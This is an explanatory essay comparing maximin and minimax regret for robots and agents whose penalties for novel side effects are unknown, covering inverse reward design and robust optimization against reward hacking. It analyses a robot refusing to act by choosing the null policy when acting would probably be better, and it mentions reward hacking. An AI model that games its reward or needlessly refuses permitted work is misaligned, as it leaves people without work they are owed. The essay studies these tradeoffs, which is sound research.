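# Maximin and minimax regret when the penalties for new side effects are unknown

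## Planning when the cost of a new kind of effect is unknown

In research on artificial agents, a side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. For example, a delivery robot may flatten a flower bed on its way to a door. Designers can assign a penalty to such a change, or the robot can learn one from demonstrations and comparisons. But the robot will eventually encounter a change that its training did not cover, and it will have to act without knowing whether that change is harmless or disastrous.

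Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has two well-known rules that a planner can use when the penalty for a new side effect is unknown, because neither needs probabilities. Maximin picks the plan whose worst possible result is best. Minimax regret compares each plan with the best plan for each possible penalty, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. The rules often lead to different choices. For example, a robot may stand still under maximin but go ahead under minimax regret.

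### The model

The usual mathematical model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses a version with five parts: the possible states of the world, the actions the agent can take, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state, and a horizon, which is the number of steps before the process ends. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to every state and time step. Here, "plan" means the same thing as "policy".

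A feature is a measurable property of the world, such as the number of flattened flowers. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then two things settle how good a policy is: the weights, and the average total of each feature over a run, which researchers call the feature counts. For side effects it helps to keep the task apart from the changes made along the way:

V(π, w) = R(π) − w₁c₁(π) − w₂c₂(π) − … − wₙcₙ(π)

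R(π) is the average task reward that policy π earns. Each cᵢ(π) is the average amount by which π changes feature i, and the weight wᵢ is the penalty per unit of that change. A negative weight means that people welcome the change. The null policy does nothing, so it earns no task reward and changes no features, and its value is 0 whatever the weights are.

### Why training leaves the weight open

Training narrows the possible values of a feature's weight through choices between options that differ in that feature. Suppose a teacher can steer the robot through a flower bed for a task reward of 8 or around it for 6, and steers it around. If the teacher chose well, then 6 is at least 8 − w, where w is the penalty for flattening the bed, so w is at least 2. Further choices of this sort narrow the range.

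If no training plan changed a feature, its c is 0 for every plan, so the product of w and c is 0 whatever w is. This means w doesn't affect the plans' values or their ranking, and a teacher who cared nothing about the feature would show the robot the same behavior as one who dreaded it. The data are equally likely under every value of w, so they provide no evidence about w.

Comparing training plans also can't reveal the penalty for a feature that every plan changed by the same amount, because that penalty lowers all their values equally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly prove that, under their inference method, adding a constant to the features in the training environment doesn't change the agent's conclusions about the weights. The term "novel feature" therefore includes features that never varied in training as well as those that never appeared.

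The main example in "Inverse Reward Design" is a robot whose designer planned for dirt paths and grass but forgot about lava. In the experiments, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. On the training maps, a reward function that penalized lava heavily would have produced the same routes as one that ignored it, so the designer's failure to mention lava gave no information about how bad lava was.

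More data of the same kind would not have helped. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied what rewards can be learned from unlimited data of three kinds: demonstrations by a person who chooses well but with some noise, exact scores for whole runs, and noisy comparisons between whole runs. None of them constrains the reward for a transition that no run can reach from the starting states. Comparisons between fragments of behavior can, because a fragment may begin anywhere, including in states that the robot could never have reached in training. A teacher can determine the weight on lava by ranking imagined fragments, but only if those fragments contain lava.

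Skalse and colleagues also show that trouble can start with a much smaller gap between training and use. Suppose that in training, a step onto soft clay leaves a footprint half the time, and the data show only that the step's average reward is 0. Rewards of 1 for no footprint and −1 for a footprint fit that average, but so do 100 and −100. If the clay in the new place is softer and every step leaves a print, the step is worth −1 under the first pair of rewards and −100 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever the probabilities of an action's outcomes differ between training and use, a reward function that fits the training data perfectly can assign the action any average reward in use. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains the same theorem. The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, which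 is natural for side effects because people mind the result of the action.

### From a single guess to a set

A robot that must act without knowing the weight w on a new effect can follow either of two simple policies. Default-allow ignores any effect with no learned penalty, which amounts to setting w to 0. Default-deny forbids such effects, as though w were infinite. In the lava illustration, the robot that takes its reward function literally follows default-allow and drives straight across. A cautious robot that avoids any terrain absent from its training goes around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that this caution would also keep the robot away from an unfamiliar thing that happened to be good, such as a giant pot of gold.

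Both defaults replace an unknown number with a definite one. Most methods for learning rewards do the same, though less openly. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that these methods usually pick an arbitrary reward function from all those that fit the feedback, then plan as if it were the true one. In one small simulation, the feedback showed only that the strength of one preference was between −0.62 and 1.02. An estimate at the midpoint could be wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate at either end could be wrong by as much as 1.64. A method that picks arbitrarily does not indicate which kind of estimate it has produced.

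The alternative is to keep every weight assignment that the evidence allows. These assignments form the uncertainty set, written W below. According to *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012), the limits of W can come from bounds that a user or an expert states in advance, answers to questions, and observed behavior. Observed behavior gives no information about a novel feature, so the limits on its weight have to come from stated bounds or answers to questions.

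The approach also assumes that the robot has noticed the novel feature and listed it as something it is unsure about. The economist Manski (2026) stresses this limit in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*. Decision theory covers "known unknowns" but not possibilities that nobody has thought of. If a robot mistakes lava for grass, the lava never enters its list, so neither maximin nor minimax regret can make the robot careful about it.

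### The two rules

If the robot had a credible probability for each weight in W, it could average over the weights and pick the plan with the highest expected value. Maximin and minimax regret are for a robot that has the set W but no such probabilities.

Maximin scores each plan by its lowest value anywhere in W and takes the plan with the highest score:

choose π to maximize the minimum over w in W of V(π, w)

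The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule in the 1940s for choosing statistical procedures. Robbins (1951) reported in the review *Statistical decision functions* that Wald thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to treat Nature as an opponent, as the rule does.

Minimax regret needs one more definition. The regret of a plan, for given weights, is the value of the best available plan under those weights minus the value of the plan chosen:

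regret(π, w) = (maximum over all available plans π′ of V(π′, w)) − V(π, w)

Regret is never negative, and it is 0 when the robot could not have done better. The rule scores each plan by its largest regret anywhere in W and takes the plan with the smallest score:

choose π to minimize the maximum over w in W of regret(π, w)

*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) says that Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret in a 1951 review of Wald's book. Regan and Boutilier write that Savage did not endorse it.

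Manski notes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, though the two rules agree only in special cases. The names add to the confusion because Wald worked with losses to be minimized, so maximin often appears in statistics as "minimax". Maximin ranks plans by their worst results alone, whereas minimax regret counts a bad result against a plan only to the extent that another available plan would have done better under the same weights. A weight assignment that makes every plan terrible can therefore dominate a maximin calculation yet add nothing to any plan's regret.

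### A robot at a shortcut

Suppose a robot can gain 10 by crossing an unfamiliar surface once. Crossing changes one novel feature by one unit, at an unknown penalty w, so it is worth 10 − w. Staying put is worth 0. Someone who knows the building has told the designer that w could be anything from 0 to 15, and the designer knows nothing else about it.

The planner needs to check only the two ends of the range of w. A plan's value is linear in w, so its lowest point lies at one end. Its regret is the maximum of several linear functions minus another linear function, which can bend only upward, so its highest point also lies at an end. For the same reason, a planner with several unknown weights needs to check only the corners of the uncertainty set. Twenty novel features, each with its own range, would give over a million corners, so Regan and Boutilier's algorithm adds the troublesome cases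 one at a time instead of listing them all.

With only these two plans, crossing is worth 10 if w is 0 and −5 if w is 15. Staying is worth 0 either way. The worst case is −5 for crossing and 0 for staying, so under maximin the robot stays.

Under minimax regret, the robot compares the largest regret of each plan. Crossing has its largest regret at w = 15, where it gets −5 and the best plan, staying, gets 0, so the regret is 5. Staying has its largest regret at w = 0, where it gets 0 and the best plan, crossing, gets 10, so the regret is 10. Since 5 is less than 10, the robot crosses.

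A third option is a detour over familiar ground. It takes longer and is worth only 4, but that value is certain because the detour has no novel effect. Maximin selects the detour, since a guaranteed 4 is better than the 0 from staying and the worst-case −5 from crossing. Adding the detour also changes the regrets, because it is now the best plan at w = 15, where crossing falls 9 short of it. At w = 0 crossing is still best, and the detour falls 6 short and staying 10 short. The largest regret is therefore 9 for crossing, 6 for the detour and 10 for staying, so minimax regret also selects the detour.

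| Plan | Value if w = 0 | Value if w = 15 | Largest regret, no detour | Largest regret, with detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −5 | 5 | 9 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | not available | 6 |

A default-allow agent crosses the surface in both versions because it assigns the surface a penalty of 0. A default-deny agent stays put in the first version and takes the detour in the second. With these numbers, maximin chooses the same plans as default-deny. Minimax regret chooses the same plan as default-allow when the only alternative is to do nothing, but a different one when a decent safe plan exists.

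These answers assume that the robot must commit to one plan. If it may toss a weighted coin, it still stays home under maximin in the first version, because any chance of crossing brings the worst case below 0. The minimax regret choice changes, however. Manski's formula for a planner who can split a population between two treatments also applies to a robot that splits its chances between two plans. Under it, the robot crosses with probability 2/3 and stays otherwise, which lowers the largest regret from 5, for crossing with certainty, to about 3.3. If the detour is available, the best mixture is to cross with probability 0.4 and take the detour otherwise, for a largest regret of 3.6. It is odd to want a robot that may ruin a floor to choose by lottery, and the simpler version, in which it picks one plan, is enough to show how the two rules disagree.

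Whether the robot is wrong to stay put depends on how likely each penalty is, which the uncertainty set does not specify. If every penalty from 0 to 15 were equally likely, crossing would beat staying two times in three and would be worth 2.5 on average. Staying would then be a refusal to act, meaning that the robot chooses the null policy although another plan would probably be better. If the penalty were almost certainly close to 15, staying would be sensible. Under maximin, the robot stays in both cases.

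All of these results depend on the figures 0 and 15, which came from someone who knew the building, not from the training data. If a feature is also new to the designer, there may be nobody to ask, and the argument that training leaves w undetermined holds for any size and either sign. If new effects keep appearing, a robot that stops at every unfamiliar one will get little done, and a robot that ignores them will eventually do serious damage. Which of the two rules, if either, behaves reasonably when nothing bounds w?

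## The case for maximin: guarding against the heaviest possible penalty

A designer who leaves something out of a reward function has not necessarily judged it harmless, so the agent should not treat the omission as permission. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, therefore use maximin to look for a policy that earns a high reward under every reward function consistent with what the agent knows.

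Such a policy is appealing because it guarantees a minimum result. If the true weights lie in the uncertainty set, the robot will do at least as well as the worst case it planned for, and no other plan guarantees more. In the shortcut example, the detour guarantees 4. But the guarantee covers only the weights in the set, so its value depends heavily on how the designer builds the set.

### Turning evidence into a set of possible penalties

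In inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot treats the reward function that its designer wrote (the proxy) as evidence about the one the designer intended. The method begins with a model of the designer, who is more likely to write a proxy if it makes the robot behave well in training by the designer's true standards:

P(proxy | w) is proportional to exp(β × w·φ̃)

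Here w is the list of intended weights, φ̃ is the list of average feature counts of the robot's behavior when it follows the proxy in training, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. In this formula the weights are rewards, so a penalty is a negative weight. Suppose the designer could write only two proxies. One sends the robot over dirt, for a true reward of 6, and the other sends it over grass, for a true reward of 5. With β = 1 the designer writes the dirt proxy about 73% of the time, and with β = 3 about 95% of the time.

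Bayes' rule then turns the model around and gives the probability of each set of intended weights once the robot has seen the proxy:

P(w | proxy) is proportional to P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability of the weights before any evidence. Z(w) adds up exp(β × w·φ̃) over every proxy the designer could have written, so a set of weights gains probability only if the chosen proxy does well under it compared with the alternatives. Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either by sampling proxies or by treating the chosen proxy as β demonstrations of the behavior it produces.

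No training route crossed lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect this calculation, and the robot stays as unsure about lava as before. If the robot maximized its average reward over the posterior (the updated probabilities), it would choose the same plan as if it were certain of the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the path with the highest reward under the worst weights in the sample. In a preliminary comparison, they got the best results by finding the worst weights separately at each step and measuring reward against the average features from training.

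Because this is maximin over a sample, the worst case depends on how many weights the robot draws. If the prior for lava is a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 10, the heaviest penalty averages about 15 with 10 draws and about 32 with 1,000.

Huang and colleagues do without a prior. They assume that an expert's policy comes within some margin ε of the best possible reward under the true weights. A set of weights is then consistent with the expert's behavior if

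w·μ_E ≥ w·μ − ε, for the feature counts μ of every policy

where μ_E is the expert's own feature counts. Each policy that the expert could have followed adds one inequality, which removes the weights under which the expert would have fallen too far short. Several experts can demonstrate in different places, as long as the same true weights apply everywhere. The set then keeps only the weights that are consistent with all of them.

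In one example, an expert takes a route that is worth 100 under one set of weights and 70 under another, while a second route is worth 90 under both. With ε = 25, both sets of weights are consistent with the expert's choice, since the expert's route is at most 20 worse than the other. In apprenticeship learning, a robot tries to do at least as well as the expert under every candidate reward, so it would copy the expert's route. A maximin robot takes the second route, because its worst case is 90 and the worst case of the expert's route is 70.

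There are far too many inequalities to list, but to test one candidate w, the planner needs only the best policy under w, which an ordinary planning algorithm can find. If that policy beats the expert by more than ε, the planner rejects w, and the inequality for that policy also rules out many other candidates. The ellipsoid method uses these rejections to narrow the search. It encloses the region that could contain the solution in an ellipsoid, tests the center, cuts away the part that the test rules out, and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. A similar test with the same planning algorithm shows whether any policy can achieve a given list of feature counts.

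Huang and colleagues prove that these two tests are enough to find the exact maximin policy in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that the planning algorithm is also exact and runs in polynomial time. The resulting policy may be a mixture, in which the robot picks one of several policies at random.

The ellipsoid method is slow in practice, so the paper also gives an approximation that treats the problem as a repeated game against an imagined adversary. In each round, the robot picks the policy that does best against the sum of the adversary's past weights, and the adversary picks the consistent weights that are worst for the robot's past policies. Both add some random noise. After T rounds, the average of the robot's policies is very likely to be within a constant times 1/√T of the maximin value, so running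 a hundred times as many rounds cuts the error bound by a factor of ten. On a 50×50 grid with 25 features, the calculation took about 55 minutes on a desktop computer.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume less about the designer. They start with a proxy and a trusted reference policy, and suppose only that the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward across the situations that the reference policy visits. Their uncertainty set contains every reward function with that correlation. They put all rewards on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and derive the worst case for any policy π:

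worst case = r × A − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − A²)

A is the average proxy reward that π earns. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the situations π visits differ from those the reference policy visits.

One way to understand the formula is to split each reward in the set into r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times some pattern uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary can choose only the pattern, and the worst one penalizes whatever π does more often than the reference policy. The robot can maximize the proxy freely if r is 1, but if r is 0, the proxy is useless and the robot can do no better than copy the reference policy.

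### What the caution achieved in experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a grid on which the robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. The robot had a direct indicator of each terrain type in the simpler conditions, but in the harder ones it received only 50 numbers per cell, drawn at random from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer used 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target either to fit a reward directly to the 50 numbers or to train a classifier and base the reward on its output.

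The paper presents the shares in a bar chart and gives no percentages in the text. With terrain indicators, the robot that used inverse reward design largely avoided lava, unlike the robot that took the proxy literally. The results were about the same when the designer fitted a reward directly to the 50 numbers. This second result is more impressive because nobody had told the robot that lava was a separate kind of terrain. Some of the weights that explained the proxy equally well gave lava's unusual numbers a very low score, which was enough to keep the robot away. All the methods did much worse with the classifier, partly because it was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target.

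However, Lavaland could not reveal the drawbacks of this caution, because the only new terrain was harmful. Lava covered one cell in twenty, so the robot could usually go around it. Whenever the robot could recognize lava, a ban on unfamiliar terrain would have worked too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions so that it does not also avoid new things that are good.

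Huang and colleagues ran a similar test with a larger share of new terrain. Their expert crossed a 10×10 grid with four terrain types, and the robot then crossed a 50×50 grid on which a fifth type covered 20% of the cells. Over 100 runs, the maximin robot never stepped on the fifth type, and it crossed the other four in roughly the same proportions as the expert. When each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction, the robot stayed farther from the new terrain but sometimes landed on it. Huang and colleagues chose only maps on which the robot could reach the goal under every consistent reward, so the experiment does not show what happens when new terrain blocks the way.

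The other experiment included a new feature that was beneficial. A cart balances a pole while moving along a track with two marked zones. In the experts' versions of the task, each step in the blue zone brought a penalty of 2 and each step in the yellow zone a reward of 2, but the robot knew neither value. After learning from an expert who had encountered only the blue zone, the robot stayed in a narrow band and avoided both zones. Once it had also learned from an expert who had encountered the yellow zone, it moved further in that direction. Maximin can therefore become less cautious about a feature as evidence arrives, but the evidence has to come from someone who has already encountered that feature.

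Liu and colleagues measured the loss from caution more directly. They compared maximin with occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), Laidlaw and colleagues' 2025 method, which maximizes the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The five tasks were traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management, watering tomatoes on a grid, and training a language model from feedback.

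| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, maximin | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The maximin policies had better worst cases on all five tasks, and far better ones on the traffic and pandemic tasks. They earned less true reward than ORPO on three tasks, but ORPO had an advantage because the experimenters chose its settings using the true reward, which a designer would not normally know.

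The negative numbers in the last column are surprising. The reference policy would score exactly 0 in that column, because every reward in the set averages 0 under it. An exact maximin planner could always fall back on that policy and so should never score below 0, which means the training evidently only approximated the maximin rule.

The results also depended heavily on the assumed correlation, r. Liu and colleagues trained traffic policies with nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9, and only the policies for 0.3 and 0.4 earned more true reward than the reference policy. They attribute the failures at low values to too much caution and those at high values to too much trust in the proxy. For a designer who does not know r, they suggest minimizing the largest regret over its possible values.

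### Where the evidence stops

None of the three methods can learn from evidence how bad a novel feature might be. In inverse reward design, the worst penalty for lava comes from the prior and the number of draws. Huang and colleagues assume that all weights lie between −1 and 1. For familiar features this assumption mostly fixes the scale, but for a terrain that no expert has met, it alone keeps the worst case finite.

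Liu and colleagues set no such limit. They point out that the correlation requirement has no effect in situations the reference policy never reaches, so the adversary can make the reward there arbitrarily bad. Their theorem guarantees that a policy's true improvement over the reference policy is at least its worst-case score, but only for policies that stay within the situations the reference policy reaches.

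The worst-case scores in the table also leave out visits to new situations, which Liu and colleagues report separately. In traffic, ORPO spent about 0.04% of its time in such situations and maximin spent none. In the tomato task, a version of ORPO with a better estimate of how far it had strayed scored −1.09 in familiar situations, which beats maximin's −1.37, but it spent about 3 steps in 100,000 in new situations, compared with 1 in 100,000 for maximin. Counting these visits, maximin has the better worst case only if the penalty for the worst new situation is more than about 13,500 on the task's scale, and the method can't determine whether it is. If the penalty has no limit, even maximin's 1 step in 100,000 makes its worst case infinitely bad.

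### When a guaranteed floor is worth its price

A robot that maximizes its worst-case outcome gives up some chance of doing better. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for accepting this. One is ambiguity aversion, the idea that people who cannot assign precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavorable. The other is risk avoidance, the idea that worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when the probabilities are precise. Ambiguity aversion can justify maximin for the robot of Huang and colleagues because that robot has no probabilities. Inverse reward design seems to need risk avoidance, since its robot calculates a posterior and still plans for the worst.

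The best-known defense of maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they will hold in it. Rawls did not recommend maximin as a general rule. According to *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024), he defended it for a choice between well-defined options when nobody can say how likely the worst outcomes are. The choice must also be final, and one option's worst outcome must be acceptable while the other's is intolerable.

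In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used this argument to support what he called the Rawlsian core precautionary principle. According to Steigleder and colleagues, the general idea behind such principles is that, under uncertainty, people must not risk a realistically possible catastrophe if they can avoid it by giving up relatively little. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster reports that scholars of precaution, Gardiner included, seem to agree that far-fetched harms do not count. Without that restriction the principle would give no guidance, because people can imagine a catastrophe following from any option, including doing nothing.

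The case for maximin is stronger when harm is irreversible. In an argument about climate policy that Steigleder and colleagues discuss, the philosopher Henry Shue warns that a weak effort to cut emissions "might be the last gamble possible". The same reasoning applies to smaller decisions. If a robot scuffs a floor, the owner can have it repaired, and the robot learns something about w for next time. But nobody can replace the last specimen of a rare plant once the robot has crushed it, and good average results from similar gambles would not make up for that loss.

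In the shortcut example, maximin selects the detour whether w is limited to 1,000 or to the original 15, but these conditions determine whether Rawls's argument supports that choice. If w could be as high as 1,000, crossing gains at most 6 over the detour but could lose 994, so the argument fits well, provided that a loss of that size is intolerable. With the limit of 15, crossing could gain 6 or lose 9, and a result of −5 is hardly a catastrophe, so the argument doesn't support the detour.

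Steigleder and colleagues doubt that real decisions meet the conditions. Climate policy has no single decision maker, its options are poorly defined, and measures against one catastrophe may carry catastrophic risks of their own. The first two problems are milder for a robot that plans with a Markov decision process, since it is one agent with a definite set of policies. The third remains, because a robot that stops in a corridor while carrying a patient's medicine may do serious harm, even though the model assigns the null policy a value of 0 under all weights.

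### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational even as a rule for Rawls's imagined choice. The main example in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi 1975) is a New Yorker who can take a tedious, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash, so maximin selects the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. Someone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

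Harsanyi traces the trouble to a lack of continuity, because the maximin decision stays the same as the probability of the worst outcome shrinks toward zero. Suppose the unfamiliar surface carries a penalty of 15 with probability p and is otherwise harmless, and no detour is available. Crossing is worth 10 − 15p on average, so it is better than staying whenever p is below two thirds. But under maximin the robot stays even if p is one in a million.

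Defenders of maximin can reply that these examples fall outside Rawls's conditions. The New Yorker has a good idea of how rarely planes crash, and turning down an excellent job is not a small loss. A robot that encounters a new feature has no comparable record to rely on.

Harsanyi answers that a decision maker cannot avoid probabilities, because choices imply them. Someone who chooses a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins over one that pays $100 if the candidate does not is in effect giving the candidate at least an even chance of winning. Harsanyi argues that following maximin likewise amounts to treating the worst case as certain or nearly certain.

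The shortcut example supports this if the gain from crossing varies. A robot that stays put when the gain is 10 acts as if it expects an average penalty of at least 10, which is not extreme when the range is 0 to 15. But under maximin, it also stays put when the gain is 14.9. That choice makes sense on average only if the expected penalty is at least 14.9. If the penalty is either 0 or 15, the probability of 15 would have to be more than 99%.

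A defender of maximin may say that the robot is guarding against a penalty of 15 without predicting one. On this view, Harsanyi's inference from choices to beliefs assumes that a rational agent maximizes some average, which is the point in dispute. Harsanyi supports this assumption by arguing that anyone whose choices satisfy a few postulates, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C, must act as though maximizing expected utility under some set of probabilities. The defender therefore has to reject at least one of the postulates.

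In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Harsanyi concedes that maximin is sometimes reasonable, but only when its choices do about as well on average as those that maximize expected utility. Rawls's conditions tend to produce such cases. If the surface is either harmless or carries the heaviest penalty, and the detour is available, then the detour is better on average when the probability of the heavy penalty is above 40% for a penalty of 15, 0.6% for a penalty of 1,000, or 0.0006% for a penalty of a million. As the designer allows for larger penalties, maximin gives the right answer at lower probabilities, but it becomes harder to judge whether the penalty is even that likely.

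## The case for minimax regret: limiting the shortfall from the best choice

A robot that follows maximin may give up a lot for its guarantee, such as the gain of 10 from crossing a surface that turns out to be harmless. Minimax regret limits both this kind of loss and the loss from acting too boldly.

Savage proposed the rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a review of Wald's book, because maximin seemed too pessimistic. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices" of statistics and gave personal probabilities the central role instead. Others, particularly Manski, now defend minimax regret.

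### Distance from the best choice

A robot that knew the true weights would choose the best plan for them. Without that knowledge, it can at least look for a plan that is never far from the best. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, find minimax regret appealing for this reason, and describe a choice's largest regret as its "maximum distance from optimality". Nearly everyone agrees that a decision maker should discard a plan if another is at least as good under all weights and better under some. But Dominitz and Manski think that no rule for choosing among the remaining plans is uniquely correct, and that people can at most defend a choice as reasonable.

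Manski also argues that regret handles errors sensibly. In a choice between two treatments based on imperfect data, the regret of a decision rule is the probability that it leads to the wrong treatment times the loss when it does. Suppose the unfamiliar surface is either harmless or carries a penalty of 15, and the robot has a sensor that is right nine times in ten. If the surface is harmless, a robot that follows the sensor stays put by mistake one time in ten and misses a gain of 10, for a regret of 1. If the surface is harmful, the robot crosses by mistake one time in ten and loses 5, for a regret of 0.5. Its largest regret is 1, compared with 5 for a robot that always crosses. Under maximin, the robot would ignore the sensor and stay put, because staying put always earns 0, while following the sensor earns −0.5 on average when the surface is harmful.

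Minimax regret weighs both kinds of error by how far the result falls short of the best choice. Manski contrasts this with the usual practice in medical trials, where researchers allow a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better and a 10–20% chance of rejecting one that is better, whatever the stakes. A default-deny robot is lopsided in the same way, since it avoids every unfamiliar harm and ignores the benefits it gives up.

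This balance also explains why a robot that is allowed to toss a weighted coin crosses with probability 2/3 when there is no detour. If it crosses with probability p, its regret is 5p when w is 15 and 10(1 − p) when w is 0. Raising p increases the first regret and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at p = 2/3.

Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio applied minimax regret to climate policy in 2021. Several dozen groups run climate models, and nobody has shown that one model is best. Weak cuts in emissions would cause large regret if the more alarming models are right, as would strong cuts if the milder ones are. The rule lets a planner weigh these errors against each other without deciding which model to believe.

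### What a limit on regret guarantees

Regan and Boutilier point out that if a plan's largest regret over the uncertainty set is d, no other policy can beat the plan by more than d on average, whichever weights in the set are the true ones. In the shortcut example without a detour, a robot that crosses gives up at most 5, while one that stays put could give up as much as 10.

The limit on regret also implies a minimum result. The robot can always do nothing, so the best available plan is worth at least 0, and a plan that falls at most d short of it is worth at least −d. For crossing, this minimum is −5, which is worse than the 0 that maximin guarantees, and somebody who cannot tolerate a loss of 5 has a good reason to prefer maximin. But if d is small, the robot has a plan that is nearly the best under every weight assignment and nearly as safe as the maximin plan.

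A small d also helps the designer decide when to stop collecting information. If d, the largest regret, is 0, the plan is optimal whatever the unknown penalties turn out to be, and the designer can stop. A maximin value does not show whether the plan is optimal, because a guaranteed result of 4 may be the most that anyone could achieve or far less than the robot could achieve if it knew more.

As with maximin, both guarantees depend on the uncertainty set. If the designer allowed for a crossing penalty of only 15 but the true penalty is 50, and staying is the only alternative, the regret from crossing is 50 − 10 = 40.

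### A game against an adversary who picks two things

Regan and Boutilier describe minimax regret as a game. The robot chooses a policy, and then an imagined adversary chooses a rival policy and a reward function from the uncertainty set. The adversary's score is the value of the rival policy minus the value of the robot's policy under that reward function. The adversary makes both choices to maximize this score, so the score equals the robot's largest regret.

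To turn the game into a calculation, they represent each policy by its visit frequencies, written f. For each state and action, f records how often the robot will be in that state and take that action, with later steps counting for less. If r is the list of rewards for every state and action, the policy's value is r·f. This is linear in f, and so are the conditions that make f a possible list of visit frequencies, which require the robot to enter and leave states in line with the transition probabilities. The problem then becomes:

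choose f and δ to minimize δ, subject to r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every reward r in the set and every rival policy g

Here g is the rival's list of visit frequencies, and δ ends up equal to the smallest achievable largest regret. This is a linear program, meaning that the goal and all the conditions are linear, and computers solve such programs quickly. The trouble is that it has infinitely many conditions. The planner needs only the conditions for the best rival at each corner of the uncertainty set, and Regan and Boutilier's method generates these as it needs them:

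1. Solve the linear program with only the conditions found so far.
2. Find the reward and rival that give the resulting plan its largest regret.
3. If that regret is no larger than δ, stop. Otherwise, add the new condition and repeat.

The shortcut example with the detour shows how few conditions may be necessary. Suppose the robot begins with the plan of crossing.

| Round | Plan | δ, given the conditions so far | Actual largest regret | Condition to add |
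|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cross | 0 | 9 | w = 15, rival takes the detour |
| 2 | Detour | 0 | 6 | w = 0, rival crosses |
| 3 | Cross with probability 0.4, otherwise detour | 3.6 | 3.6 | None |

In the third round, no choice by the adversary can produce a regret above 3.6, so the plan is optimal. This limit is lower than the maximum regret of 6 for a robot that must commit to the detour, because linear programs allow mixtures of plans.

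### Why regret is harder to compute than the worst case

Step 2 is the difficult one because the adversary chooses both r and g. The rival's value r·g multiplies one unknown by the other, so the problem is no longer linear. Regan and Boutilier rewrite it with a yes-or-no variable for whether the rival takes each action in each state. With ten states and five actions, there are 50 such variables and almost ten million possible rivals. Maximin has no rival, so once the robot has a plan, the adversary chooses only r, and the plan's value is linear in r. The version of maximin that Regan and Boutilier tested needed only a pair of linear programs and took much less time.

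In their tests, the method needed few rounds and made most of its improvement early, but each round could be slow. Exact computation was practical only for small problems. They also tried a faster approximation that lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. Its average error in the minimax regret was well under 10%. However, the approximation can miss the adversary's best move, so its δ may be too low. A designer who wants the guarantee must therefore run the exact version of step 2, at least on the final plan.

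Xu and Mannor (2009) proved that finding the minimax regret policy is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for it would therefore also solve many other problems for which nobody has found such a method. They also gave algorithms that are efficient under favorable conditions.

Minimax regret is much easier to compute when a robot is unsure about only a few penalties. If each of k novel features has its own range of possible penalties, the uncertainty set has 2ᵏ corners. An ordinary planner can find the best policy at each corner, and one linear program can then find the plan whose largest regret over the corners is smallest. With three novel features, the planner has to solve eight problems. Regan and Boutilier's test problems were harder because every combination of state and action had its own unknown reward, and 50 unknowns give more than a quadrillion corners.

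In larger problems, a planner can save work by finding in advance every policy that is optimal for some reward in the set, because the adversary's rival is always one of these. Regan and Boutilier published a way to do this in 2010. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) replaces the linear programs in their search with a more direct test of which rewards make a policy optimal.

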